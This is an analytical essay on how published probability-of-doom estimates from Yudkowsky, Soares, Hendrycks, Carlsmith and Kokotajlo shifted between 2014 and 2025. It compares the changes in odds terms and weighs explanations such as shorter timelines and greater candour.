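Some of the apparent rise since 2021 comes from a change in whose estimates were reported. Three survey respondents answered close to 70 percent on misalignment, and because they were anonymous, nobody can check what they thought in 2025. The 2025 headlines quoted Yudkowsky and Soares. If those two gave the survey's two answers near 97 percent, their estimates may hardly have changed in four years. Harms's range for the current trajectory shows that a MIRI researcher could still give a figure below 95 percent in 2025.

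Soares comes closest to having given repeated estimates, but the question he was answering changed too. If he had later become certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, his 77 percent would have risen to about 90 percent without any change in his views on alignment.

MIRI's researchers came to expect AGI sooner. In a poll in autumn 2023, their median estimate was nine years away, or about 2032. A similar change in Soares's timeline could explain much of the difference between his 2021 and 2025 figures. Going from 90 to 95 percent would still roughly double the odds, from 9:1 to 19:1. However, he called the 2021 figure too low when he gave it, and he dropped the 2070 deadline in 2025, so his view may have changed less than that.

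Greater willingness to speak probably also played a part. Yudkowsky's remark about not panicking people suggests he had held back before 2022. In March 2023 Scott Alexander could still write only that Yudkowsky "seems to think" the risk is above 90 percent, and had trouble naming other well-known pessimists who had given a specific number. But this explanation is limited, because Soares's 5 percent was in a major newspaper in 2014, and by 2025 Yudkowsky was telling people to stop making up such numbers. The 2025 book also gave reporters a reason to ask both Yudkowsky and Soares for a number.

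The evidence that MIRI researchers really changed their minds is strongest for the period before 2022, and it comes mostly from their own accounts. Yudkowsky recalled once putting the probability of survival at about 50 percent. Soares became more hopeful in early 2015 and later lost that hope. Their published numbers do not show either change.

### People outside MIRI who moved

Hendrycks reported a much clearer change. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes him as saying in 2023 that his p(doom) was over 80 percent and had been about 20 percent two years earlier. His odds therefore rose from about 1 to 4 to more than 4 to 1, a roughly sixteenfold increase. His figures are easier to compare than Soares's because he used the same term for both, although he gave the earlier one from memory and didn't define "doom".

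Carlsmith raised his estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from about 5 percent in 2021 to more than 10 percent by May 2022. This roughly doubled the odds, from 1:19 to at least 1:9, as would a change from 90 to 95 percent. Kokotajlo gave 65 percent for Carlsmith's catastrophe in 2021, 70 percent for "AI doom" in 2023 and 70 to 80 percent in 2025.

A probability that starts near 100 percent has little room to rise, so the larger increase in Hendrycks's figure does not necessarily mean that the events of those years affected him far more than they affected Soares. If Soares had started at 90 percent and multiplied his odds by 16, as Hendrycks did, he would have ended at 144 to 1, or 99.3 percent. His "at least 95%" in 2025 is compatible with a change that large, and also with no change since 2014.
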